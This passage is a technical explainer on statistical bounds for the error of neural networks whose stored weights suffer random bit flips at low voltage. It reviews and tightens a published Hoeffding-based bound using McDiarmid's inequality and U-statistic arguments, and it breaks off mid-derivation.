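# How far the measured error of a neural network with randomly corrupted weights can lie from its expected error

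## What is the expected error of a network with corrupted weights, and why does a measurement miss it?

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a memory chip then stores them. If some of the memory cells fail, the network runs with weights that differ from the trained ones and may misclassify inputs it would otherwise get right. To measure how often this happens, engineers inject random faults into the stored weights, run the network on a set of test inputs and count the mistakes. The count depends on which inputs and faults they tried, but they want to know the error rate over all inputs the network could receive and all faults the hardware could produce.

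Concentration inequalities bound how far the average of a sample is likely to lie from its expectation. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues used one to derive a bound for networks with faulty weights in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020; presented at MLSys 2021). The paper is mostly about saving energy, and the bound takes up about a page of its appendix.

### How a chip stores a weight

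Trained weights are real numbers, but chips built to save energy usually hold them as short integers. The conversion is called quantization. With m bits per weight, a weight can take at most 2^m distinct values. In the simplest scheme that Stutz and colleagues consider, each layer of the network has a range from −q_max to q_max, just wide enough for its largest weight, and the range consists of equal steps of width

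Δ = q_max / (2^(m−1) − 1).

The chip stores each weight as an integer v, which is the weight divided by Δ and then truncated or rounded. The network uses Δv as the weight. For m = 8 and q_max = 1, the step Δ is 1/127, or about 0.008, and v runs from −127 to 127.

A weight stored as v = 50 stands for 50/127 ≈ 0.394. In two's complement, the usual binary code for signed integers, the highest of the eight bits counts −128 and the others count 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 50 is 00110010. If the lowest bit flips, the memory holds 00110011, which is 51, and the weight becomes 0.402, a negligible change. If the highest bit flips, the memory holds 10110010, which is 50 − 128 = −78, and the weight becomes −0.614. A single failed cell has then changed the sign of the weight and moved it by slightly more than q_max, half of the entire range. The size of the jump doubles from each bit to the next higher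 one.

The details of the integer code therefore matter much more with faults than without them. Stutz and colleagues compared the signed scheme above with one that uses unsigned integers, proper rounding and a range that need not be symmetric around zero. With intact weights, the two networks had almost the same error, 4.36% and 4.32%. When 0.5% of the stored bits flipped, the error was 24.76% with the signed scheme and 11.28% with the unsigned one.

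Quantization also changes the weights, but far less than bit errors can. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, an extended version of the same study, measured both changes as signal-to-noise ratios. Rounding to 8 bits gave a ratio of 33.6 decibels, so the average squared weight was about 2,300 times the average squared rounding error. Flipping 1% of the bits brought the ratio below zero decibels, so the average squared error exceeded the average squared weight. Rounding errors are also fixed once training ends, whereas the bit errors are unknown until someone has the particular chip.

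### Why bits flip at low voltage

Accelerators, which are processors specialised for running neural networks, keep weights in on-chip memory called SRAM. Reading and writing this memory accounts for a large part of the energy they use. Dynamic power varies with the square of the supply voltage, so lowering the voltage is an effective way to save energy. Below a certain voltage, V_min, some cells begin to fail, so that the chip writes a 0 and reads back a 1, or the reverse. Some cells fail at higher voltages than others because manufacturing leaves each one slightly different, and the share of failing cells grows exponentially as the voltage drops. Stutz and colleagues report measurements on 32 SRAM arrays in which accepting failures in about 1% of the cells would save roughly 30% of the memory's energy compared with running at V_min.

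Ordinary error correction does not protect the weights at such rates. Common codes repair one flipped bit per memory word, and at a failure rate of 1%, a 64-bit word has a 13.5% chance of containing two or more flipped bits.

Stutz and colleagues use the random bit error model for both their experiments and the bound. Every stored bit flips independently with the same probability p, the bit error rate, regardless of which weight it belongs to, its position in that weight, or whether it holds a 0 or a 1. To simulate a chip, a program draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each bit and flips the bit if u ≤ p. Keeping the same draws while reducing p simulates raising the voltage on the same chip, so that some cells recover and no new ones fail.

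A fault pattern is one complete random draw of which stored bits flip, and w′ denotes the resulting corrupted weights. The pattern stays fixed for a given chip at a given voltage, so these faults are called persistent, unlike transient faults, which affect different cells at different times. The randomness in the model therefore mainly represents variation between chips. Real chips do not follow the model exactly; on one that the researchers examined, the errors lined up along columns of the memory.

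### Clean error, expected robust error and measured robust error

Write f(x; w) for the class that the network with weights w assigns to an input x, and y for the correct class. The clean error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies with intact weights:

clean error = P(f(x; w) ≠ y).

The expected robust error R has the same form, with the corrupted weights in place of the intact ones:

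R = P(f(x; w′) ≠ y).

R is the probability that the network makes a mistake when a labelled input and a fault pattern are both chosen at random. Averaging over inputs with the pattern held fixed gives the per-pattern error r(w′), which is in effect the error rate of one particular chip. Averaging over patterns with the input held fixed gives q(x, y), the probability that a random chip gets that input wrong. The average of r over all patterns and the average of q over all inputs both equal R.

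Nobody can compute R exactly. A network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights has about 44 million stored bits and hence 2 to the power of 44 million possible fault patterns, and the distribution of inputs is known only through examples. Testers therefore take n labelled examples and l fault patterns, try every pattern on every example and report the average:

R̂ = (1/(nl)) · Σ_j Σ_i 1[f(x_j; w′_i) ≠ y_j].

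Here j runs over the n examples and i over the l patterns, and the bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. R̂ is the measured robust error. The gap is the difference between R and R̂, in percentage points. A bound on the gap always comes with a confidence 1 − δ. If δ = 0.01 and a tester repeatedly drew new examples and new patterns and computed the bound each time, the bound would fail in at most 1% of the repetitions.

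The "robust error" R is the error on ordinary inputs when the network's weights are damaged. In much of the literature, the term usually means the error on manipulated inputs, such as images with nearly invisible changes that an attacker has chosen to cause a misclassification, or images degraded by blur and noise.

The damage is also random, so a bound on R does not limit the error that an attacker can cause by choosing which bits to flip. Stutz and colleagues use the name "robust test error" both for the measured error under random faults and for the worst result of such an attack. One of their networks had an error of 33.86% after at most 320 chosen flips, but a measured error of only 6.71% under random faults with p = 1%, which flip about 440,000 of its bits on average.

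### A published set of measurements

That network belongs to a group that makes a good running example. Stutz and colleagues trained SimpleNet, a convolutional network with 5,498,378 weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. They stored each weight in 8 bits and tested the network on n = 10,000 images not used in training. To model the faults, they simulated l = 50 chips. They drew the random numbers for these chips once and reused them for every network and bit error rate, so differences between networks do not come from differences in the draws.

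The classifier is old and small by current standards, but its measurements are public in full. They cover many bit error rates and training methods, and include a repetition on one million fault patterns. Three versions are enough for most purposes. The first uses the more robust of the two integer codes and no other protection. The second adds weight clipping, which keeps every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 during training and makes the network's decisions depend on more weights. The third also adds random bit errors at a rate of 2% during training, so that the network learns to tolerate them.

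| Version | Clean error | R̂ at p = 1%, 50 patterns | Standard deviation across the 50 patterns | R̂ at p = 1%, one million patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust integer code only | 4.32% | 32.05% | 6 points | 31.97% |
| With weight clipping | 5.44% | 7.18% | 0.16 points | 7.19% |
| With clipping and bit errors in training | 5.42% | 6.71% | 0.11 points | 6.73% |

At p = 1%, about 7.7% of the weights have at least one flipped bit, and about 55,000 weights have their highest bit flipped. Even so, two of the three versions are barely affected.

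In the extended version of their paper, Stutz and colleagues say they evaluated on 9,000 test images, but they use n = 10,000 to calculate their bound. Comparisons with their figures should therefore use 10,000. With 9,000 images, the term proportional to 1/√n in a bound would be about 5% larger, which makes no substantial difference.

### Two finite samples in one table

The raw result of such a test is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each fault pattern and a column for each example. Here is an invented one with four patterns and five examples, where 1 stands for a mistake:

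| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w′₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| w′₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| w′₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| w′₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Column average | 25% | 0% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 40% |

The measured robust error R̂ is 8 mistakes in 20 trials, or 40%. Much of it comes from the third pattern, which must have hit some important weights, and from the third example, which the network gets wrong under every pattern. If the tester had drawn another harmless pattern like the first instead of the third, R̂ would have been 25%. If the tester had kept the same patterns but drawn an easy example like x₂ instead of the third, R̂ would have been 20%.

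The gap therefore comes from sampling both patterns and examples, and adding more of one does not remove the error due to the other. If the tester keeps these four patterns and adds ever more examples, the row averages converge to the true errors of the four chips, but those chips may be a poor sample of all chips. If the tester instead keeps the five examples and adds ever more patterns, the column averages converge to the true values of q for those five inputs, which may be unusually hard or easy. The repetition with one million patterns likewise added patterns but kept the same test images. It moved R̂ by less than a tenth of a point for all three networks, so 50 patterns had already given nearly the same average, but this does not show whether the images are typical.

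A table in which every fault pattern is tested on every example is a crossed design, and its nl entries are not all independent. Entries in the same row share a fault pattern. A bad pattern makes mistakes more likely across the whole row, and the covariance between two entries in the row equals the variance of the per-pattern error r(w′). Entries in the same column share an example, and their covariance equals the variance of q(x, y). Only entries that share neither a row nor a column are independent.

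These covariances are small for each pair, but they add up over the 10,000 entries in a row of the real table. For the network with only the robust integer code, the average of 500,000 independent trials with an error rate of 32% would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. But that network's per-pattern errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the choice of patterns alone gives the average over 50 patterns a standard deviation of about 6/√50 ≈ 0.85 points. This is roughly thirteen times as large, and it does not include the variation from the choice of images.

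### Hoeffding's inequality

For independent values there is a simple and very general bound on the gap, which bears the name of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Let Z₁, …, Z_n be independent random values between 0 and 1. Then, for every ε > 0,

P(mean − expectation ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Replacing each Z with 1 − Z shows that the same bound holds in the opposite direction, expectation − mean ≥ ε. This is the direction that matters for safety, because it covers the case where the true error is higher than the measured one.

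The proof starts from the fact that, for any s > 0, the probability that the mean exceeds its expectation by at least ε is at most exp(−snε) times the expectation of exp(s · Σ(Z_j − E[Z_j])). Because the values are independent, that expectation is a product of n factors, one for each Z_j. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8) for any distribution of Z_j on values between 0 and 1. Multiplying these bounds gives exp(−snε + ns²/8), which equals exp(−2nε²) when s = 4ε. The proof fails without independence because the expectation then does not split into factors.

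To obtain a margin for a chosen confidence, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ln(100) is about 4.605, and ε = √(4.605/20,000) ≈ 0.0152, or about 1.5 percentage points. This result applies to the clean error because the test images are independent draws and the intact weights do not change. The version with a measured clean error of 4.32% therefore has, with 99% confidence, a clean error below 5.84% over all inputs from the same source. This is a range-only bound because it uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. It would give the same margin for a network that is wrong half the time. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

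Treating the 500,000 entries of the full table in the same way does not give a valid guarantee. Putting 500,000 in place of n gives a margin of 0.21 points, and the ten billion entries of the million-pattern experiment would give 0.0015 points. But those ten billion entries still involve only 10,000 images, and with so many patterns, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the choice of images. A valid bound has to account for the examples and the patterns separately, and the 2021 proposition does so by applying Hoeffding's inequality once to each.

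## What does the published bound say, and how is it proved?

The bound is Proposition 1 in the appendix of the paper by Stutz and colleagues. It applies to a crossed design whose n examples and l fault patterns are all independent draws. For every ε > 0,

P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ (n + 1) · exp(−nε² · l / (√l + √n)²).

This limits the probability that R̂ is at least ε higher than R. The second form of the proposition starts from a chosen confidence and gives a margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

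R < R̂ + √(ln((n + 1)/δ) / n) · (√l + √n)/√l.

The margin is easier to read if L stands for ln((n + 1)/δ). Since (√l + √n)/√l equals 1 + √(n/l), the margin is

√(L/n) + √(L/l).

More test examples shrink √(L/n), and more fault patterns shrink √(L/l). However many patterns the tester tries, the margin stays above √(L/n).

The formula includes neither the bit error rate p nor the number of weights. A network with a hundred times as many weights would have the same margin for the same n and l, because each trial still yields only a 0 or a 1.

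The first form looks like Hoeffding's inequality with nl/(√l + √n)² in place of the number of independent trials. This quantity is always smaller than both n and l. In the running example, 10,000 test images and 50 patterns give a table of 500,000 entries, but the quantity is only about 44. With one million patterns the table has ten billion entries, and the quantity is about 8,264, which is still less than the number of images.

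### Splitting the gap

The proof separates the error due to the choice of patterns from the error due to the choice of examples. Write q_j for q(x_j, y_j), the probability that a random fault pattern makes the network misclassify example j. Write q̂_j for the share of the l patterns that actually did so, which is the column average in the table of results. R̂ is the average of the q̂_j. Adding and subtracting the average of the q_j gives

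R̂ − R = (1/n) · Σ_j (q̂_j − q_j) + [(1/n) · Σ_j q_j − R].

The first term is the pattern part of the gap, which would disappear if the tester could try every possible pattern on these n examples. The term in square brackets is the test-set part, which would remain because it depends only on the examples.

The small table with four patterns and five examples can illustrate this. Its column averages are below, together with invented values for the true probabilities q_j:

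| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured share q̂_j | 25% | 0% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| True probability q_j | 30% | 5% | 90% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Difference in points | −5 | −5 | +10 | +5 | +15 | +4 |

Suppose R is 30%. The gap is then 10 points. The patterns contribute 4 points, and the examples contribute 6 because these five are harder than average.

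For any number α between 0 and 1, if the whole gap is at least ε, then either the pattern part is greater than αε or the test-set part is at least (1 − α)ε, because otherwise the two would add up to less than ε. The probability of such a gap is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events, and the proof bounds each probability separately.

### Bounding the pattern part

Take a single test example. The patterns are independent draws, so the l entries in its column are independent zeros and ones with expectation q_j. Hoeffding's inequality gives

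P(q̂_j − q_j > αε) ≤ exp(−2lα²ε²).

Stutz and colleagues write exp(−lα²ε²) here, without the factor of 2 in the exponent. This makes the expression larger, so the inequality remains true, but the margins are √2 times as large as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

The pattern part is the average of n such differences, one for each example. Because all columns share the same patterns, these differences are not independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to their average. The proof gets around this with the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. Over all n columns,

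P(q̂_j − q_j > αε for at least one j) ≤ n · exp(−lα²ε²).

If no column exceeds its true value by more than αε, the average over the columns can't either, so the bound on the worst column also bounds the pattern part. In the small table, this step bounds the 15 points of the fifth example, although only the average of 4 points enters the gap.

The proof holds whether or not the examples share patterns. Stutz and colleagues remark that each example could have its own set of l patterns, although their tests use the same 50 for all examples. They also remark that the bits within a pattern need not fail independently. The patterns must be drawn independently from one distribution, but that distribution could, for example, favour faults that line up in the memory.

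### Bounding the test-set part

The values q_1, …, q_n lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the test examples. Because the examples are independent draws, so are these values, and each has expectation R. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to their average:

P((1/n) · Σ_j q_j − R ≥ (1 − α)ε) ≤ exp(−n(1 − α)²ε²).

The factor of 2 is missing again. There is only one average to control here, so this step needs no union bound.

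### Making the exponents agree

Adding the two bounds gives

P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ n · exp(−lα²ε²) + exp(−n(1 − α)²ε²).

The value of α is still free. The two exponents are equal when √l · α = √n · (1 − α), that is, when

α = √n / (√l + √n).

With this value, lα² and n(1 − α)² both equal nl/(√l + √n)². The two exponentials are then equal, and n of them plus one more add up to n + 1 times that exponential, which completes the proof. Setting this bound equal to δ and taking logarithms gives L = ε² · nl/(√l + √n)², so the margin is ε = √(L/n) + √(L/l).

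The published proof has a misprint here. In the denominator of α, the root sign covers all of l + √n, but the proof needs √l + √n. For 10,000 examples and 50 patterns, the printed formula gives an α of about 8, although α must be less than 1. The proposition itself has the correct expression.

Equal exponents keep the formula short, but this α does not give the smallest possible margin, because only one of the two exponentials has the factor n in front of it. This choice divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among n + 1 events. In each of the first n, a different example's column average is too far from its true value, and in the last, the test set as a whole is unrepresentative. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, each event may have a probability of about one in a million.

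### The opposite direction

The derivation so far concerns a measured error that is too high. The opposite direction follows from the same replacement as in Hoeffding's inequality: every entry in the table becomes 1 minus itself, and the difference between the average and its expectation becomes R − R̂. The new entries are independent in the same places as the old ones, so every step of the proof goes through. Therefore

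P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ (n + 1) · exp(−nε² · l / (√l + √n)²).

The second form of the proposition gives an upper limit on R, so it needs this version. Stutz and colleagues prove the bound on R̂ − R and then state the upper limit on R without mentioning the change of direction.

To have both directions hold at once, a tester has to add the two failure probabilities, which replaces n + 1 with 2(n + 1) in the formula. This raises the margin only slightly, from 4.1 to 4.2 percentage points with 10,000 images, one million patterns and 99% confidence.

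### A margin for every test example

The proof controls the worst column, so it bounds every column as well as the average. With the same confidence, every measured share q̂_j is within √(L/l) of its true probability q_j, in whichever direction the tester has chosen. Stutz and colleagues mention this stronger result in a remark and say that the margin is the same for all examples. This margin is αε, the pattern part of ε, so it is much smaller than the full ε when there are many patterns.

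With one million patterns and 10,000 images, α is 1/11 and the margin for each image is about 0.37 percentage points. If 2% of the simulated chips misclassify an image, fewer than 2.4% of all chips that follow the fault model would misclassify it. This margin holds for all 10,000 images at once with 99% confidence, so the tester can pick out the images most affected by faults after seeing the results and still use the same margin.

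For one image chosen before the test, the same form of Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.21 points. Covering all the images makes the margin about 1.7 times as large. The margin depends on the number of images only through a logarithm, so with 100,000 images it would be 0.40 points for each.

The guarantee covers only the images in the test set. Another photograph of a frog has its own value of q, which could be anything between 0 and 1. With only 50 patterns, even the tested images have a margin of 52.6 points, so the bound does not rule out that half of all chips misclassify an image that all 50 simulated chips classify correctly.

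### The size of the margin

For the million-pattern test with 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and (n + 1)/δ is 1,000,100, so L is about 13.82. The test-set part of the margin is √(13.82/10,000) ≈ 0.0372 and the pattern part is √(13.82/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0037. Together they make 0.0409, or 4.1 percentage points. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives these margins, all in points and with 99% confidence:

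| Test examples n | Fault patterns l | Pattern part | Test-set part | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 52.57 | 3.72 | 56.28 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 3.72 | 4.09 |
| 10,000 | unlimited | 0 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.67 |

Stutz and colleagues give margins of 4.1 and 1.7 points, which match the formula with δ = 0.01. They write "δ=0.99" when they introduce these figures, but 0.99 is the confidence, 1 − δ. Setting δ = 0.99 would give margins of 3.3 and 1.4 points and a confidence of only 1%. When they describe the experiment later in the appendix, they correctly say that the deviation is at most 4.1% "with probability at least 99%". The extended version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2023, contains the same error and the same correct statement later on.

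The margin depends only weakly on the confidence. Raising the failure probability δ from 1% to 99% lowers the margin from 4.1 to 3.3 points, and lowering δ from 1% to one in a million raises it to only 5.3 points. This is because the factor n + 1 already adds about 9.2 to L, while the step from δ = 0.99 to δ = 0.01 adds 4.6.

With the 50 patterns of the main experiments, the bound is almost useless. The network with weight clipping had a measured robust error of 7.18%, but the proposition guarantees only that its expected robust error is below 63.5%. For the network with the robust integer code alone, the limit is 88.3%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The two measured errors differ by 25 points, but the margins are too wide to establish that clipping lowers the expected error.

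With one million patterns, the margin is 4.1 points, which is small enough to distinguish the clipped network from the unclipped one. The expected robust error is below 11.3% for the clipped network and above 27.9% for the unclipped network, each with 99% confidence. But the margin is still large compared with the effect of the faults on the better networks. At p = 1%, faults raise the measured error of the clipped network from 5.44% to 7.19%, an increase of less than half the margin. Training with bit errors lowers the robust error by a further 0.46 points, a difference far too small to confirm when each error has a margin of 4.1 points.

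Reducing the margin from 56 points to 4.1 took 20,000 times as many runs of the network. More patterns could remove at most another 0.37 points, so Stutz and colleagues conclude that stronger guarantees require larger test sets. This is true of their formula, but a sharper proof can also reduce the test-set part of the margin. That part is 3.7 points in their bound, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 points for the clean error on the same 10,000 images.

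### The million-pattern experiment

Stutz and colleagues ran the large test so that l would be much greater than n, which makes the pattern part of the margin small. They repeated the evaluation at p = 1% for the three networks of the running example. For the extended version, they added three networks with a refined form of weight clipping. They had noticed that only a few layers have large weights, so they gave each layer its own limit, proportional to the range of its weights in a network trained without clipping.

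In the table below, the number after ± is again the standard deviation across patterns, not a margin of error for the average. The last column is the standard deviation measured on a million patterns, divided by √50. It indicates how far an average over 50 random patterns typically lies from the average over all patterns on the same images.

| Network | R̂, 50 patterns | R̂, one million patterns | Difference in points | Typical difference |
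|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust integer code only | 32.05 ± 6% | 31.97 ± 6.35% | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| With weight clipping | 7.18 ± 0.16% | 7.19 ± 0.20% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| With clipping and bit errors in training | 6.71 ± 0.11% | 6.73 ± 0.15% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clipping by layer | 6.53 ± 0.14% | 6.52 ± 0.14% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Clipping by layer, 1% bit errors in training | 6.36 ± 0.20% | 6.29 ± 0.20% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
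| Clipping by layer, 2% bit errors in training | 6.12 ± 0.13% | 6.12 ± 0.14% | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The averages for the three added networks agree as closely as those for the first three. For the five clipped networks, we would expect about this much agreement because the spread between patterns is small. The difference of 0.07 points in the fifth row is about two and a half times the typical size, which is a little unusual but not alarming among six comparisons. The close agreement in the first row is partly luck, since another 50 patterns could easily have given 31% or 33% for that network.

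Stutz and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that their main results generalize well. The evidence is strong for fault patterns, because a million patterns are enough to estimate the average over all patterns on these images very closely. The part of the real gap due to fault patterns was therefore at most about a tenth of a point in the main experiments, although the proposition allows it to be more than 52 points.

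Fifty patterns would not be enough for every network. If a network misclassified every input under half of the fault patterns and none under the other half, its expected robust error would be 50%, but the average over 50 patterns would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The proposition has to hold for such a network too, because it uses only the range of the outcomes. Fifty patterns work well for the networks in the table because their errors vary much less from one pattern to the next, which the formula does not take into account.

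The standard deviations agree less closely than the averages. They rose from 0.16 to 0.20 points for the network with clipping and from 0.11 to 0.15 points for the one also trained with bit errors. A standard deviation estimated from 50 values is uncertain by 10% or more, so chance may explain much of the increase. Rare patterns that do unusual damage could also explain it, since a sample of 50 would probably not include them. The published averages and standard deviations are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

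The experiment used the same images throughout, so it doesn't measure the test-set part of the gap. The values q_j lie between 0 and 1 and have expectation R, so their standard deviation is at most √(R(1 − R)). The standard deviation of their mean, which is the typical size of the test-set part, is therefore at most √(R(1 − R)/n). For the network with weight clipping, whose error is about 7.2%, this limit is 0.26 percentage points. The average of its error over 50 patterns has a standard deviation of only 0.03 points. For this network, the choice of images may therefore have contributed more to the gap than the choice of patterns, even with only 50 patterns, and the additional 999,950 patterns could not reduce the images' contribution.

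## How much tighter can the bound be without further assumptions?

Four changes to the proof of Proposition 1 reduce its margin by a factor of more than two and a half, from 4.1 to about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and one million fault patterns, and from 56 to about 21.5 points for 50 patterns. The changes need no new measurements and, like the original proof, assume only that the examples and the patterns are independent draws and that each trial yields a 0 or a 1.

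All four apply known inequalities. The proof by Stutz and colleagues uses only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. McDiarmid's inequality and the matching argument below come from the general theory of concentration. The figures use n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, and limit how far R can lie above R̂.

### Restoring the factor of 2

The published proof omits the factor of 2 in the exponent of the standard Hoeffding inequality, as given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*. The factor comes from the variance of a value between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4. Omitting it amounts to allowing a variance of 1/2, twice that maximum.

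With the factor restored, every other line of the proof stays the same, including the choice of α. The result is

P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ (n + 1) · exp(−2ε² · nl/(√l + √n)²),

and the margin becomes √(L/(2n)) + √(L/(2l)), where L is again ln((n + 1)/δ). Both parts shrink by a factor of √2. The margin falls from 4.09 to 2.89 points with one million patterns and from 56.3 to 39.8 points with 50.

A better division of the failure probability helps too. Instead of the equal shares in the published proof, the test-set part can get half of δ, while the n columns of the table share the other half. The margin is then

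√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(2n/δ)/(2l)).

With one million patterns, the margin is 1.63 + 0.27 = 1.90 points, a full point less than with equal shares. With 50 patterns, it is 39.7 points, which is almost no improvement because nearly all of the margin comes from the pattern part, where the logarithm still contains n.

### Averaging over rows instead of columns

That n comes from the union bound over the columns of the table. Working with the rows instead makes the union bound unnecessary.

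Hold the n examples fixed and write q̄ for the average of their true probabilities q_j. This is the error rate that the tester would find on these examples after trying every possible fault pattern. With the examples fixed, the average of row i depends only on pattern i. The l row averages are therefore independent, they lie between 0 and 1, and each has expectation q̄. Their mean is R̂, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

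P(q̄ − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2lt²).

The inequality holds for every possible test set and therefore also for a random one. For the test-set part, the same inequality gives P(R − q̄ ≥ u) ≤ exp(−2nu²), as before. Setting each of the two probabilities equal to δ/2 and adding t and u gives the margin

√(ln(2/δ)/2) · (1/√n + 1/√l).

This comes to 1.79 points with one million patterns and 24.6 points with 50. The logarithm in the pattern part has dropped from 14.5 to 5.3, which reduces that part by about 40%, from 38.1 to 23.0 points with 50 patterns but only from 0.27 to 0.16 points with one million.

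Without the union bound, the tester loses the separate margin for each test example, because the row argument bounds only the average over all columns. A pattern part of 0.16 points, averaged over 10,000 images, could in principle come entirely from 16 images that every simulated chip classified correctly and nearly every other chip would misclassify, with no error in the remaining 9,984.

Whether to keep the union bound therefore depends on the number of patterns. With one million, keeping it raises the bound by about a tenth of a point, from 1.79 to 1.90, and also provides a margin of 0.27 points for every tested image. With 50, keeping it raises the bound by 15 points, and the margin for each image is 38 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

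### McDiarmid's inequality

The row argument still adds two worst cases, a test set as unrepresentative as its half of δ allows and equally unlucky fault patterns in the same experiment. The gap is that large when both occur, but this is much rarer than either occurring alone, so a bound on the whole gap at once can be tighter.

McDiarmid's inequality provides such a bound. It extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to other functions of independent variables, and Colin McDiarmid discussed it in his 1989 survey *On the Method of Bounded Differences*. Zhao explains in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* that a function of many independent variables is concentrated near its expectation if it is Lipschitz, meaning here that no single variable can change its value by much.

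To state it exactly, let F be a function of independent random variables X_1, …, X_N. Suppose that replacing X_k by another value, while all the others stay the same, never changes F by more than c_k. Then, for every ε > 0,

P(E[F] − F ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² / (c_1² + … + c_N²)).

If F is the average of N values between 0 and 1, then each c_k is 1/N, the squares of the c_k sum to 1/N, and the bound is Hoeffding's inequality again.

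The measured robust error R̂ is a function of n + l independent variables, the n examples and the l patterns. The nl entries of the table depend on one another, but this no longer matters because the inequality requires only the variables that determine the entries to be independent. Replacing one example changes one of the n columns, so it moves R̂ by at most 1/n. Replacing one pattern changes one of the l rows, so it moves R̂ by at most 1/l. In the small table with four patterns and five examples, replacing the hardest example with an easy one lowered R̂ from 40% to 20%, exactly the limit of 1/5. Replacing the worst pattern with a harmless one lowered it from 40% to 25%, less than the limit of 1/4, which would have allowed a drop to 15%.

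The sum of squares is n · (1/n²) + l · (1/l²) = 1/n + 1/l. The margin is therefore

√(ln(1/δ)/2 · (1/n + 1/l)),

or 1.52 points with one million patterns and 21.5 points with 50. The two parts now combine like the sides of a right triangle, whose hypotenuse is shorter than the sum of the sides. The logarithm also contains 1/δ instead of 2/δ because there is only one event left to control.

The encyclopedia article *McDiarmid's inequality* outlines a proof that reveals the variables one at a time and updates the expected value of F after each one. This running expectation starts at E[F] and ends at F. Given the earlier variables, the k-th update has expectation zero and its possible values span a range no wider than c_k. By Hoeffding's lemma, the expectation of exp(s · update) given those variables is therefore at most exp(s²c_k²/8). Multiplying these limits and choosing s = 4ε/(c_1² + … +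 c_N²) gives the result.

R̂ needs only two stages. Given the test set, the expectation of exp(s(q̄ − R̂)) is at most exp(s²/(8l)), because R̂ is an average of l independent row averages. The expectation of exp(s(R − q̄)) is at most exp(s²/(8n)). Multiplying the two bounds gives exp(s²(1/n + 1/l)/8), which leads to the same margin. This is the row argument again, but it multiplies expectations of exponentials instead of adding failure probabilities.

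### U-statistics and the matching argument

The bound can be improved once more by using the fact that R̂ is a U-statistic, a kind of average that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. A U-statistic is defined by a sample of independent observations and a function h of a few of them, called the kernel. It is the average of h over all ways of choosing that many different observations from the sample. For example, the usual sample variance is the average of (x − y)²/2 over all pairs of observations x and y.

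A two-sample U-statistic takes its arguments from two separate samples. A familiar example in machine learning is the AUC, which measures how well a program's scores separate positive cases, such as patients with a disease, from negative ones. Ignoring ties, its measured value is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score. Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*, note that this is the Mann–Whitney statistic, a classical tool for comparing two samples. R̂ has the same form. One sample consists of the fault patterns, the other of the test examples, and the kernel is 1 if the network with the given fault pattern gets the given example wrong and 0 otherwise.

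*Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1963) contains Hoeffding's inequality for independent values and also derives bounds for U-statistics. The method, in Section 5, splits the dependent sum into groups of independent terms. For a crossed design, such a group is a matching, which is a set of pairs in which no pattern or example occurs twice.

The small table shows how this works. Pair the first pattern with the first example, the second with the second, and so on. Then shift the examples by one place and pair again, starting over at x₁ after x₅. After five rounds, every pattern has met every example exactly once:

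| Round | Pairs | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w′₁x₁, w′₂x₂, w′₃x₃, w′₄x₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 25% |
| 2 | w′₁x₂, w′₂x₃, w′₃x₄, w′₄x₅ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 50% |
| 3 | w′₁x₃, w′₂x₄, w′₃x₅, w′₄x₁ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 50% |
| 4 | w′₁x₄, w′₂x₅, w′₃x₁, w′₄x₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 50% |
| 5 | w′₁x₅, w′₂x₁, w′₃x₂, w′₄x₃ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 25% |

The five averages have a mean of 40%, which is R̂. Each outcome has expectation R, and the four outcomes within a round are independent because no two share a pattern or an example. The rounds depend on one another because they reuse the same patterns and examples.

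In general there are M = max(n, l) rounds, each with k = min(n, l) independent pairs. Write V_1, …, V_M for the averages of the rounds, so that R̂ is their mean. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of a mean is at most the mean of the function's values. The exponential function is convex, so for every s > 0,

exp(s(R − R̂)) ≤ (1/M) · Σ_m exp(s(R − V_m)).

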